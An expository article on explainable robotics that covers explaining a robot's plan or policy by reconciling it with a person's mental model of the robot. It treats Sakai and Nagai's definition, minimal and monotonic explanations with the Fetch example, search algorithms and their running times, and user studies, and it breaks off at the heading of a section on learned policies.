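# Explaining a robot's behaviour from the differences between its policy and a person's model of it

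## What does it mean to explain a robot by comparing two models?

Explainable robotics is the study of robots that can give people reasons for their behaviour. It draws on automated planning, machine learning and the psychology of explanation, and much of it starts from the observation that people ask for reasons mainly when a robot does something they did not expect. Researchers usually trace people's expectations to a mental model, which is a person's picture of what the robot is trying to do, what it can do and the state of the world around it. The robot chooses its actions using its own model, and where the two models differ, behaviour that is sensible by the robot's model can confuse the person watching. One way to explain the behaviour is to find the difference between the models and tell the person the part that matters.

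In *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai and Nagai (2021) give the example of a person who asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink, and the robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. Someone who thought it was going to the refrigerator may ask what it is doing, and the answer is that it is getting a drink from the pantry. Someone who knows that the pantry drinks are warm may ask how that will produce a cold one, and the answer is that the robot will pour the drink into a cup and add ice. Someone who thinks there is a cold drink in the refrigerator will ask why the robot is going to the pantry at all. The robot could answer that the person's younger brother drank the cold one this morning, or that the person will want a cold drink when heading out later.

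Which of these answers is useful depends on what the person already believed. If they saw the brother finish the last cold can, they learn nothing from being told about it, but they may still need to hear about the ice.

The sorting into "what", "how" and "why" questions comes from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of philosophical and psychological research on explanation. A "what" question asks for facts. A "how" question asks for the causes without which the event would not have happened. Miller ranks "why" questions as the hardest, because answering one means undoing what happened and simulating something else. "Why" questions are also contrastive, meaning that the person asking has an alternative in mind, called the foil, which here is the refrigerator.

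Miller also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". Physics explains how come planets are round, while a designer's purpose explains what ball bearings are round for. Sakai and Nagai's two replies follow this distinction and give different reasons. In the first, the brother drank the cold can, so the refrigerator is empty and the person is missing a fact about the kitchen. In the second, the robot is thinking of later, which most naturally means that the cold can is still there and the robot is leaving it alone, so the person is missing a fact about the robot's goal.

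There is some direct evidence that surprise makes people want explanations. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) had 33 people from academic institutions read descriptions of a kitchen robot doing something unexpected. Across 120 responses, each extra point on a five-point surprise scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% interval 1.9 to 5.6). The sample is small and the participants only read about the robot, but the effect is large.

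### States, actions, plans and policies

To compare two models one has to write them down. A state is a description of the world at one moment, as far as it matters for the task. An action takes the world from one state to another, at some cost. In the planning notation that Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, use, a state is simply the set of facts that are true in it, and each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can do it), facts it makes true and facts it makes false. A model then has five parts,

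$$M = \langle F, A, I, G, C \rangle,$$

where $F$ is the list of possible facts, $A$ the actions, $I$ the starting state, $G$ the goal and $C$ the cost of each action. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from $I$ to a state in which the goal holds. It is optimal if no other such sequence costs less.

The pantry example fits this form. Suppose all actions count equally, so the optimal plan is the one with the fewest actions. The refrigerator plan has three: go to the refrigerator, take the cold can and bring it. The pantry plan has four: go to the pantry, take a can, pour it over ice and bring it. The refrigerator plan is optimal as long as the starting state includes "there is a cold can in the refrigerator". Removing that fact alone makes the pantry plan optimal, because the precondition for taking the can from the refrigerator is no longer met.

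A fixed sequence of actions works less well when an action can have more than one outcome. A robot can instead use a policy, a rule $\pi$ that gives the action to take in each state. Sakai and Nagai use "plan" and "policy" interchangeably because a robot with a model of its environment can derive a plan from its policy. This works when outcomes are certain, but when they are uncertain, one policy can produce many different sequences, so the two terms need to be distinguished.

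The standard model for uncertain outcomes is the Markov decision process. In the definition that *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, it consists of

- a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $P$, which say how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action;
- a reward function $R$, which gives a number for each transition;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

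"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Rewards replace the costs and goals of the planning notation. Murphy (2024), in an overview also called *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the sum $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, and an optimal policy as one that maximises the expected return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at 15 steps away and 0.84 at 17, so the robot gains slightly by reaching it sooner. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that a robot can use to find a good policy through trial and error, usually without knowing $P$ and $R$ beforehand.

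A Markov decision process also assumes that the robot can observe the state. In a real kitchen, some of the state is hidden, such as the contents of a closed refrigerator, and many differences between a robot and a person concern facts that one of them has not seen.

### Three models and one notation

Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish three models, and their symbols will serve from here on.

- $M^R$ is the robot's model, the one it plans with.
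- $M^H$ is the person's own task model, the one the person would plan with if doing the task themselves.
- $M^R_h$ is the person's model of the robot: what the person takes $M^R$ to be. It produces the person's expectation of the robot.

$M^H$ and $M^R_h$ are easy to confuse. Sreedharan and colleagues mention a case where they differ, in which a toddler makes an optimal chess move. The move is consistent with a good player's $M^H$, since they would have made it too, but it still surprises them because it doesn't fit $M^R_h$, which here is their model of the toddler. Surprise therefore depends on $M^R_h$, and this model may be wrong about what the robot is able to do, because a person may expect it to do something it cannot.

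The robot cannot access $M^R_h$, so it must use an estimate, $\tilde{M}^R_h$. If the estimate is wrong, the robot will explain things the person already knew and leave out what puzzles them.

Symbols vary between papers, and the same symbol can mean different things. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017), which introduced model reconciliation, uses $M^H$ for the person's approximation of the robot's model, written $M^R_h$ here. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), a later survey by three of the same researchers, uses $\Pi^H$. Sakai and Nagai put the holder of a model in the superscript and its subject in the subscript, the reverse of $M^R_h$. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026), a review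 of explanation in robots, uses the same order as Sakai and Nagai.

| Source | Robot's model | Person's own task model | Person's model of the robot | Robot's estimate of that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sreedharan and colleagues | $M^R$ | $M^H$ | $M^R_h$ | $\tilde{M}^R_h$ |
| Chakraborti and colleagues, 2017 | $M^R$ | none | $M^H$ | none (assumed known) |
| Chakraborti and colleagues, 2020 | $\Pi$ | none | $\Pi^H$ | also $\Pi^H$ |
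| Sakai and Nagai | $\Pi^R$ | $\Pi^U$ | $\Pi^U_R$ | $\Pi^R_U$ |
| Marfil and colleagues | $\Pi^R_R$ | $\Pi^H_H$ | $\Pi^H_R$ | none |

Sakai and Nagai first use $\Pi^R_U$ for the robot's estimate of how the user would do the task. They treat it as an estimate of what the user expects of the robot only after dropping the assumption that the user and the robot have the same abilities.

### Sakai and Nagai's definition

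Sakai and Nagai's definition starts with a decision space, a function that takes an action and a state and returns the next state and a cost. This is close to what "model" means above. A planning procedure $\mathbb{A}$ turns the decision space and a constraint $\tau$, such as "the result must be optimal", into a policy. They assume that people work this way too, each with a decision space, a constraint and a procedure. Nobody can observe these inner policies directly, not even their owners, so the robot and the person compare interpretable versions of them.

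The robot then has something to explain when its own policy differs from the one it thinks the person expects:

$$\mathbb{A}^R(M^R, \tau^R) = \pi^R \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{A}_h(\tilde{M}^R_h, \tau_h) \neq \pi^R.$$

Here $\mathbb{A}_h$ and $\tau_h$ are the procedure and constraint by which, as far as the robot can tell, the person arrives at an expectation.

An explanation is a piece of information $\varepsilon$ that removes the mismatch by changing the person's decision space:

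$$\tilde{M}^R_h + \varepsilon \rightarrow \hat{M} \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{A}_h(\hat{M}, \tau_h) = \pi^R.$$

The procedure and the constraint are the same before and after. Only the model moves, and the same kind of reasoning that used to lead to the refrigerator now leads to the pantry. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is the news that the cold can has gone. The corrected model $\hat{M}$ does not have to equal $M^R$. The person may still be wrong about the robot's battery or the layout of the cellar, so long as the trip to the pantry follows. (Finding the smallest $\varepsilon$ that will do is a search problem in its own right.)

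Sakai and Nagai acknowledge other ways to close the gap. The robot could change its plan to suit the person. A designer debugging the system could look at the algorithm. Researchers in reinforcement learning often display the policy. Sakai and Nagai choose to correct the person's decision space because they see a difference in decision spaces as the central problem for a robot that works among people.

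A person can have exactly the right model and still fail to see why a plan is best, because the planner can consider far more alternatives than they can. Correcting the person's model wouldn't help, since it is already right. Chakraborti and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which they call inference reconciliation. Its remedies include simplified models and answers to specific questions about the plan.

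### Why reciting the policy is not enough

Under this definition, presenting the policy $\pi^R$ alone does not count as an explanation. A policy gives the robot's action in each state, whereas a decision space describes what actions lead to and their costs. Hearing the policy, the person learns that the robot will go to the pantry, which answers "what are you doing?". But the person's model still has the cold can in the refrigerator, so by the same reasoning they would still conclude that the robot should fetch it.

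Even when a robot only recites its policy, a person who trusts it can sometimes infer the reason for its behaviour. If it went to the pantry, for example, the person may presume that the cold drinks have run out. Miller describes this kind of reasoning, which philosophers call abduction, as going from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would make it unsurprising. But the pantry trip fits both of Sakai and Nagai's answers equally well, the empty refrigerator and the can saved for later, and reciting the policy gives the person no way to choose between them.

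In one scenario from a survey by Wang and colleagues, a person asks a robot to load used cups into the dishwasher, and the robot leaves the cups on the table and goes to open the dishwasher first. The person is missing the fact that the robot cannot open the dishwasher while holding things. Participants rated the usefulness of several kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. Explanations that named only an action averaged 1.53, those that named only the overall goal averaged 1.59, and those that gave the key circumstances behind the decision averaged 4.38. A long list of the robot's current intentions, the closest thing in the survey to reciting a plan, averaged 3.34. These ratings measure how useful the explanations seemed, and nobody checked whether participants could predict the robot better afterwards. Still, the ordering is what one would expect from the definition.

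Explanations that give reasons can have the same fault if the reasons hold only in the robot's model. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues called these explanations soliloquies. For example, a robot might report that it has to be where a drink is to take one, that the pantry has drinks, and that no better plan exists. All of this is true in $M^R$, but someone who believes in the cold can will think the last part is false, and the report doesn't address that belief. Chakraborti and colleagues grant that a soliloquy may help an expert who is debugging the system and knows how it works, but they consider it "wholly inadequate" for most other people.

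Sakai and Nagai make a similar complaint about explanations of image classifiers and diagnostic systems. People accept joint pain as a reason to diagnose influenza because it agrees with their own judgement. If the system had relied on a scraped knee instead, an explanation that said so would be accurate but would convince no one.

### Four requirements

From the definition Sakai and Nagai derive four things that a robot needs before it can explain itself.

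1. *An interpretable decision space.* The states and actions must mean something to the person, so that the person's own way of planning yields some policy when applied to them. This is hard because nobody can write rules for every situation, while the models that robots learn for themselves often come in terms that a person still has to interpret.
2. *An estimate of the person's model.* The robot needs $\tilde{M}^R_h$, and strictly also an idea of how the person plans. This is hard because what people want, what they can observe and how many options they consider are entangled.
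3. *A selection of what to say.* The robot must pick out the information that will lead this person to its policy. This is hard because the right balance of simplicity and accuracy varies: one person is content to know that the drink will arrive, and another wants the route.
4. *A form in which to say it.* The robot has to put $\varepsilon$ into words or pictures. This is hard because the person has to decode the message, and what they take from it may not be what the robot put in.

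An everyday example from the same survey shows how estimating the listener's model and selecting what to explain depend on each other. Most people already know that a locked front door needs a key. A toddler whose parents have always opened the door may need to hear about the key, the keyhole and which way to turn. An adult would find the same instructions absurd, so the speaker has to estimate what the listener knows in order to choose what to explain.

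The fourth requirement covers cases where the person misunderstands what the robot tells them, but not cases where they don't believe it. The plus sign in the definition assumes that they accept it.

Of the four, the estimate of the person's model has drawn the sharpest criticism. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that an assistive robot knows the person's mental model, since spelling out an entire mental model would burden the person. It instead has a large language model predict the difference between the two models from the person's question and the robot's own data, without an explicit $\tilde{M}^R_h$. It also drops the condition that an explanation must make the plan come out optimal, so the robot can correct the person's belief about where something is even when no plan depends on it.

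Even so, the scheme is still in use. Marfil and colleagues (2026) adopt Sakai and Nagai's questions, formula and four requirements. However, they apply the correction to the person's actual model of the robot, whereas Sakai and Nagai apply it to the robot's estimate of that model, which is the only one of the two that a robot can compute with. Marfil and colleagues also sort the questions differently from Miller. They group "why are you going to do it?" with "what" and "how", and count only "why this instead of that?" as a question about alternatives. This changes little for a robot that follows the definition, because it has to compare its policy with the expected one in either case, and the expected policy is the foil.

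## How does a planning robot find the smallest correction to a person's model?

In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues treated deciding what to tell a puzzled person as a search problem, which they called the model reconciliation problem. The robot starts with its own model $M^R$, the person's model of the robot $M^R_h$, and a plan $\pi^*$ that is optimal in $M^R$. It must find corrections to $M^R_h$ that make $\pi^*$ optimal in the person's model too. To study the search by itself, Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot already has $M^R_h$, in the same notation as its own model.

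Let $C(\pi, M)$ be the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$, which is infinite if the plan does not work there, and let $C^*_M$ be the cost of the cheapest plan in $M$. The robot has something to explain when

$$C(\pi^*, M^R) = C^*_{M^R} \quad \text{but} \quad C(\pi^*, M^R_h) > C^*_{M^R_h}.$$

The person either believes a lower-cost plan exists or thinks the robot's plan will fail. Chakraborti and colleagues count any set of corrections as an explanation if it narrows the gap, in the person's model, between the cost of the robot's plan and the cost of the best plan, and they call the explanation complete if it closes that gap.

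A correction may need to show the person that no other plan is shorter, as well as that the robot's plan works. Suppose someone thinks that the robot from the pantry example cannot handle ice, and that there is a cold can in the cellar. Once they learn that the robot can handle ice, they see that the pantry plan is possible, but a trip to the cellar still looks one action shorter, so they have a reason to object.

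### Models as lists of statements

To search for corrections, the robot first breaks each model into separate statements. There are six kinds: a fact holds at the start, a fact is part of the goal, an action requires a fact, an action makes a fact true, an action makes a fact false, and an action has a certain cost. The differences between the two models are the statements that appear in only one of them.

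A single edit adds one statement to the person's list or removes one. The robot may only add statements that are true in its own model and remove statements that are not, so it cannot get the person to agree by telling them something false. If the two models differ in $k$ statements, the person could end up with any of $2^k$ models, from an unchanged $M^R_h$ to an exact copy of $M^R$.

Chakraborti and colleagues search these models with A*, a standard algorithm that always continues from the cheapest option found so far. The search works as follows:

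1. Start with $M^R_h$ and no edits.
2. Take the candidate model with the fewest edits and run a planner in it, to find out what the best plan there costs.
3. If $\pi^*$ costs the same, stop. The edits made so far are the explanation.
4. Otherwise, create a new candidate for each remaining difference by making one more edit, and go back to step 2.

The search tries every set of one edit before any set of two, so the first explanation it finds is also the shortest. All edits count equally here, but the same algorithm would work if the robot gave a higher penalty to corrections that are hard to explain.

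Among candidates with the same number of edits, the search first tries those that change actions in $\pi^*$ or in the plan that currently looks best to the person. An edit to any other action changes the cost of neither plan, so it cannot be the edit that finally eliminates the difference between their costs.

### The Fetch robot

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, because otherwise it may topple over. This isn't obvious to someone new to the robot. To carry a block from one location to another, the robot plans four actions: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put down the block. The person's plan would leave out tucking the arm.

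The two models differ in three statements:

- *Arm rule:* moving requires a tucked arm.
- *Torso rule:* moving requires a lowered torso.
- *Tuck effect:* tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The robot's model contains all three, and the person's contains none. Both models also contain a separate crouch action, which only lowers the torso. Three differences give only eight possible models, few enough to check by hand. In the table, every action has a cost of 1.

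| What the person has learned | Best plan in the person's model | The robot's four-action plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 actions: pick up, move, put down | Works, but one action too long |
| Arm rule | 4 actions: pick up, tuck, move, put down | Optimal |
| Torso rule | 4 actions: pick up, crouch, move, put down | Fails, because the torso is still raised |
| Tuck effect | 3 actions: pick up, move, put down | Works, but one action too long |
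| Arm rule and torso rule | 5 actions: pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | Fails, because the torso is still raised |
| Arm rule and tuck effect | 4 actions, with tuck | Optimal |
| Torso rule and tuck effect | 4 actions, with either tuck or crouch | Optimal, but tied |
| All three | 4 actions, with tuck | Optimal |

The robot could give all three statements, which Chakraborti and colleagues call a model patch explanation. But only the arm rule is enough by itself. It is therefore the minimally complete explanation, the shortest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the person's model. Someone who knows only the arm rule won't know that the torso matters, but they can see why the robot tucks its arm.

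### Explanations that survive further learning

Suppose the robot gives this explanation, and the person later reads in a manual that Fetch must lower its torso before moving. They now know the arm rule and the torso rule, but not that tucking lowers the torso. In their model the robot needs both a tuck and a crouch, so learning a true fact has made them wrongly think that a plan they previously understood will fail.

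Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if this cannot happen. Let $\Delta$ be the set of all differences between the models. A set of corrections $\mathcal{E}$ is monotonic if the plan is optimal in $M^R_h + \mathcal{E}'$ for every $\mathcal{E}'$ with

$$\mathcal{E} \subseteq \mathcal{E}' \subseteq \Delta.$$

The minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest set of statements that passes this test. No single statement passes it in the Fetch example. The arm rule is complete by itself but stops being complete when the torso rule is added, and the other two statements are incomplete by themselves.

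The explanation that Chakraborti and colleagues give has two statements, the torso rule and the tuck effect. The only thing left to learn after that is the arm rule, and the table shows that the plan is optimal both before and after the person learns it, so the pair passes. (As printed, their explanation names the move from the second location back to the first, which must be a slip, since the plan doesn't contain that move.)

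However, the arm rule and the tuck effect also pass. The person then has only the torso rule left to learn, and the plan stays optimal when they learn it. So there are two minimally monotonic explanations, consistent with the same paper's general result that such explanations need not be unique. Sreedharan and colleagues use the Fetch robot to show that the shortest complete explanation need not be part of the shortest monotonic one. That is true of the pair they give, but the arm rule is part of the other pair.

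The choice between the two pairs seems to matter in practice. A robot that has already mentioned the arm rule can make its explanation stable by adding one more statement. Someone who hears only the torso rule and the tuck effect will see tucking and crouching as equally good, and might ask why the robot didn't crouch. If crouching were slightly better, this pair would not even be complete. The pair with the arm rule doesn't have this problem, because that rule makes tucking unavoidable.

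To find a monotonic explanation, the algorithm starts from the robot's own model and looks for the largest set of statements that the robot can safely omit. Omitting the tuck effect alone makes the plan fail, so the algorithm never has to consider omitting it together with anything else. Omitting either rule alone is safe, but omitting both brings back the three-action plan. The robot can therefore omit only one rule, and the explanation consists of the other rule and the tuck effect.

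Stability also matters when a robot has to explain several plans to the same person, because the minimal explanation of today's plan may make last week's plan look wrong.

### Lengths and running times

A simpler option, the plan patch explanation, lists only the differences that concern actions in the robot's plan. It is easy to compute, but it can be too long or incomplete. In the Fetch example, all three differences concern tucking or moving, so the plan patch is as long as the full patch. In the pantry example, the only difference concerns the starting state, so the plan patch would be empty and the person would stay puzzled.

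Chakraborti and colleagues compared the types on four problems in each of three standard planning domains: BlocksWorld (stacking blocks), Rover (collecting data on another planet) and Logistics (delivering packages). They used the full model as the robot's model and randomly deleted preconditions and effects from it to make the person's model. Lengths in the table are counted in statements.

| | Model patch | Plan patch | Minimally complete | Minimally monotonic |
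|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always complete? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Always stable? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Length, Fetch | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Length, BlocksWorld | 10 | 4–8 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
| Length, Rover | 10 | 9–10 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Length, Logistics | 5 | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |
| Seconds, BlocksWorld | No search needed | No search needed | 12–127 | 305–1,101 |
| Seconds, Rover | No search needed | No search needed | 13–105 | 2,018–3,801 |
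| Seconds, Logistics | No search needed | No search needed | 71–100 | 9–14 |

How much shorter the explanation gets depends on the domain. In Rover, the robot can leave out at least 80% of the differences. In Logistics, it can leave out at most one of five, and in half of the problems it has to mention them all. Stability adds less length than the Fetch example might suggest. In Rover and Logistics, the shortest monotonic explanation was exactly as long as the shortest complete one. Finding the monotonic explanation took more computing time in BlocksWorld and Rover. It took less in Logistics because nearly every difference matters there, so a search that starts from the robot's model soon runs out of statements it can omit.

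The bigger problem is that the search time grows steeply with the number of differences. In BlocksWorld, Chakraborti and colleagues increased the number of differences from 3 to 10 and timed the search for a minimally complete explanation. The slowest searches went from about 18 seconds to nearly two hours. This growth is expected because ten differences give 1,024 possible models, and each one that the search visits requires its own run of an optimal planner. A household robot's model could easily differ from a person's in more than ten ways.

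Prioritizing relevant edits helped in BlocksWorld, where it cut the time for one problem from 168 seconds to 73, but it had almost no effect in the other two domains. The rule against extending a bad omission was more effective for monotonic explanations. In BlocksWorld, the search visited between 32 and 128 of the 1,024 models.

Chakraborti and colleagues also tried skipping the optimality test. Their approximate method accepts a set of corrections if

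- the robot's plan works in the corrected model;
- the plan has become cheaper than it was in the person's original model, or the plan the person expected no longer works;
- every action in the robot's plan produces something that a later action or the goal needs.

These checks are quick, but they don't guarantee that no better plan exists. In most test problems, the approximate method gave explanations of the same length as the exact method and took about as much time. In two Logistics problems, it was more than twice as fast, but its explanations had only three statements. The shortest complete explanation for those problems has five, so they must have been incomplete.

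A larger speed-up came from logic. Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, write each model as a set of logical clauses about what is true at each time step. If the robot's plan has $n$ actions and $g_t$ stands for "the goal holds at step $t$", the claim to explain is

$$\neg g_0 \wedge \neg g_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg g_{n-1},$$

that is, no shorter plan reaches the goal. This follows from the robot's clauses but not from the person's. The robot needs the smallest set of its own clauses that would make it follow for the person too, and a separate check makes sure that the plan itself works.

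This method gets more information from each failed attempt. When a candidate explanation isn't enough, the algorithm finds a set of the robot's clauses from which any successful explanation must include at least one, because the claim doesn't follow if the person lacks them all. The next candidate is the smallest collection that includes at least one clause from every such set found so far (a minimum hitting set). In the Fetch example, someone who knows neither the arm rule nor the torso rule will still believe in the three-action plan, whatever they know about tucking. One failed attempt therefore shows that every explanation needs at least one of the two rules, so the algorithm never has to test the tuck effect by itself.

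Vasileiou and colleagues compared the logic-based method with the 2017 A* code on problems from the same three domains. When the models differed only a little, the two methods took similar amounts of time. When the researchers removed several preconditions and effects from every action, A* hit the limit of 1,500 seconds on all twelve problems, while the logic-based method solved each of them in between 0.2 and 137 seconds. The logic-based method wasn't always faster, and took 125 seconds on one BlocksWorld problem that A* solved in 9.5. Vasileiou and colleagues also point out that the problem is complete for a complexity class above NP, so every algorithm will probably be too slow on some cases.

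### Two studies with search-and-rescue maps

Chakraborti and a partly different team ran two studies to find out whether people want short explanations and can use them, which the work above does not show. In both, a robot is inside a damaged building and a human commander is outside with an old map. Rubble has blocked some corridors and collapsed walls have opened others, so the robot's best route may look strange on the commander's map.

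In one study, people played the robot. Each participant saw the true map, a planned route and a teammate's faulty map, and had to convince the teammate that the route was correct and optimal by marking changes on the faulty map. They did this for 12 routes. Twelve participants got only these instructions, and another ten were also told to use as little information as they thought necessary. (There were 27 recruits, aged 18 to 29, but five had misunderstood the instructions and the researchers dropped their data.)

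The researchers then sorted the explanations by type. Most participants who weren't asked to be brief marked every difference between the maps, while most of those who were asked marked a minimal set of differences that was enough to make the route optimal. Very few in either group gave plan patches.

The researchers predicted that people would leave out irrelevant details without being asked, but they reported that this prediction failed. They suggest this was because the full list of changes was short and nobody was in a hurry. That seems plausible, but it weakens the case for always minimising explanations. People evidently can find a minimal explanation, and do so when they have a reason to be brief. If a robot has three things to say and the listener has time, a full patch may be fine.

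The study can't show whether people would choose to explain a route by pointing out differences between maps, because the instructions told them to do so. Participants were more inclined to agree that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments. Some compared the route with particular alternatives or added up costs.

Others left out changes that the teammate could work out by watching. If the teammate sees the robot drive through a corridor they thought was blocked by rubble, they can conclude that it is clear. The 2017 algorithms cannot account for this. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) does so by treating each explanation as an action that changes the person's model and letting physical actions change it too. An ordinary planner can then choose the robot's physical actions and explanations together.

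In the other study, 27 people aged 19 to 31 played the commander. They saw the robot's route on their own map and had to say whether it was optimal or merely workable. They could also pass or ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. They also believed they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, although none of the routes were impossible. Everyone received $10, plus a bonus of up to $10 depending on their score.

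Each participant saw 12 maps. On half of them the robot used its own optimal plan, and anyone who asked for an explanation got a full patch, a minimally complete explanation or a plan patch at random. (On the other maps the robot could also show a plan chosen partly or wholly to fit the commander's map.)

Participants who asked for an explanation usually gave the right answer afterwards, whichever type they received. After a full patch or a minimally complete explanation, the right answer was always "optimal", so participants could also have got it right by assuming that explained routes were optimal. Plan patches are a better test because on four or five of the maps (the paper gives both numbers) they could show that the route worked but not that it was the best one. Participants generally chose correctly on these maps too, which suggests that they were comparing routes on the corrected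 map. Most participants also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

These results are limited evidence because the samples are small and the participants are young and mostly male. The researchers report the results as charts without significance tests, and the accuracy figures cover only participants who asked for an explanation. An earlier version of the paper by Chakraborti and colleagues mentions 382 cases that called for an explanation, but 27 people with 12 maps each can produce at most 324, so it is unclear what totals some of the percentages are based on.

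The most important limitation is probably that the models differed only in their maps. The algorithm treats a blocked corridor and an unknown precondition as the same kind of difference, but they may be quite different for a person. A person can see on a map how a blocked corridor affects a route, but has to work out the consequences of "moving requires a lowered torso".

### People are not optimal planners

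The definition of a complete explanation assumes that the person can find the best plan in whatever model they have, which is clearly false in general. Someone may overlook a shorter plan that their own model allows, in which case they have no objection to the robot's plan and need no explanation. Someone else may fail to see that the robot's plan is optimal in their model, and they need inference reconciliation.

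The commander study has signs of both. About 40% of the time, participants didn't ask for an explanation when the robot's route was suboptimal on their map. This is a lot, because a right answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, and so asking raised the expected score whenever an explanation would improve the chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points. Chakraborti and colleagues think the most likely cause is the limits of human inference, and they count it as a limitation of the theory. Participants also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was optimal on their map, though the threat of losing 400 points may have made them cautious.

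Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that people aren't perfectly rational, but reply that the studies found the explanations useful anyway. They add that the definition could include a more realistic account of what people expect, with little change to the search. The 2017 paper already suggests one such account, in which the person considers any near-optimal plan, or the best few plans.

This reply seems right for simple cases. On a small map, or with Fetch's four actions, most people can find the best plan or something near it. The reply is much less convincing when the robot needs a powerful planner to establish that its plan is optimal, because even a person with a perfectly corrected model would have to trust the robot's claim. None of the studies tested problems like that.

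A more practical way out is to let people say which alternatives they have in mind. If $\hat{\Pi}$ is the set of foils that the person has named, the robot only needs corrections that make its plan at least as good as those:

$$C(\pi^*, \hat{M}) \leq C(\pi', \hat{M}) \quad \text{for every } \pi' \in \hat{\Pi}.$$

Suppose a person believes that there are cold cans in both the refrigerator and the cellar, but asks only about the refrigerator. They then need to hear only about the refrigerator, whereas a complete explanation would also cover the cellar. The person only has to compare the plans they thought of, rather than search through all possible plans, but they may think of the cellar next and have to ask again.

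Sreedharan and colleagues also suggest showing the person an example of a plan that does what they wanted but has a higher cost. One example doesn't prove that every such plan is worse, but it may be enough to make the robot's choice understandable. They say researchers are still far from modelling the limits of human reasoning accurately, which a robot would need to do to predict how much work an explanation will be for the person.

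### Beyond classical planning

Everything so far uses classical planning, where actions have predictable outcomes and facts are either true or false. Researchers have since extended the idea to other settings, including Markov decision processes and, in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024), problems that involve probabilities. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) gives a logical account in which the user and the agent have different theories of the world. An explanation is needed when a sequence of actions achieves the goal according to the user's theory but not the agent's, regardless of whether the sequence is optimal.

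*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) also looks at whether plans work, for systems that combine discrete steps with continuously changing quantities, such as battery charge. The person believes a task is possible, but the robot knows it isn't and has to explain why no plan exists.

One example is a warehouse robot that has to carry a box across a grid of 24 cells. It starts with 10 units of charge and loses charge at a rate of 2 in an ordinary cell and 4 in a cell with an oil spill, where the floor is slippery. It can recharge at one station. The person doesn't know about some of the obstacles or about the oil. Sarwar's method goes through the routes that the person might suggest:

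1. It ignores the battery and checks whether the route is open on the robot's map. If an obstacle is in the way, that is the explanation, and the person's map loses that connection.
2. If the route is open, it checks the battery using the person's own beliefs. If the charge runs out even then, the person wouldn't expect the route to work, so there is nothing to explain.
3. If the route should work according to the person, it checks the battery using the robot's model. The route has to fail here, because the task is impossible. The method then looks for a smallest group of constraints that cannot all hold together and traces them back to a stretch of the route, such as the oily cells before the charging station.

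This takes an average of 0.2 seconds for a single route. Going through all the routes takes an average of 1,387 seconds, but a few very long runs raise that average, and most of the twelve test runs took less than four seconds. In one warehouse problem, raising the limit from 10 moves to 15 increased the number of routes from 64 to 98,862 and the time from 3 seconds to more than three and a half hours.

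The full explanation for that last case is also large, with 3 missing connections and 41,513 stretches of route on which the battery constraints cannot all hold. No person could take in such a list, which is strangely long for a problem with so few cells. The obvious correction would be to tell the person which cells are slippery and how fast the battery drains there, so that they could rule out the routes themselves. But Sarwar's method cannot yet update the person's beliefs about continuous quantities, which Sarwar leaves to future work.

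## How can a robot explain a learned policy that surprises someone?

The search that explained Fetch's tucked arm relied on both models being lists of statements, and on a planner that could find the best plan for any version of the person's list. A robot that has learned its policy by reinforcement learning may have neither the lists nor such a planner.

Many robots with learned policies learn a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, which estimates the return from taking that action and acting well from then on. They don't build a model of what their actions do. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot penalised for being near stairs. The robot learns a lower number for the route past the stairs and takes another route, but the number doesn't show that the stairs were the reason.

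When outcomes are uncertain, the robot also has to compare averages over many possible runs instead of the costs of fixed plans. A person who wants to see why its choice was good has to make the same comparison.

The person's expectation is usually incomplete. Someone watching a taxi may expect only that it will set off towards its passenger. They have no view on what it should do in most other states, so the robot cannot check its whole policy against their expectations.

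A robot that is still learning can also surprise people by sometimes trying actions just to find out what they do. *Grounding Insight* (2026) examines 816 statements by people who had watched learning agents, and reports that observers often took this exploration for randomness or thought the agent wasn't learning. The methods below don't help with this, since they explain a policy after training has finished.

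### Changing the environment until the expected behaviour appears

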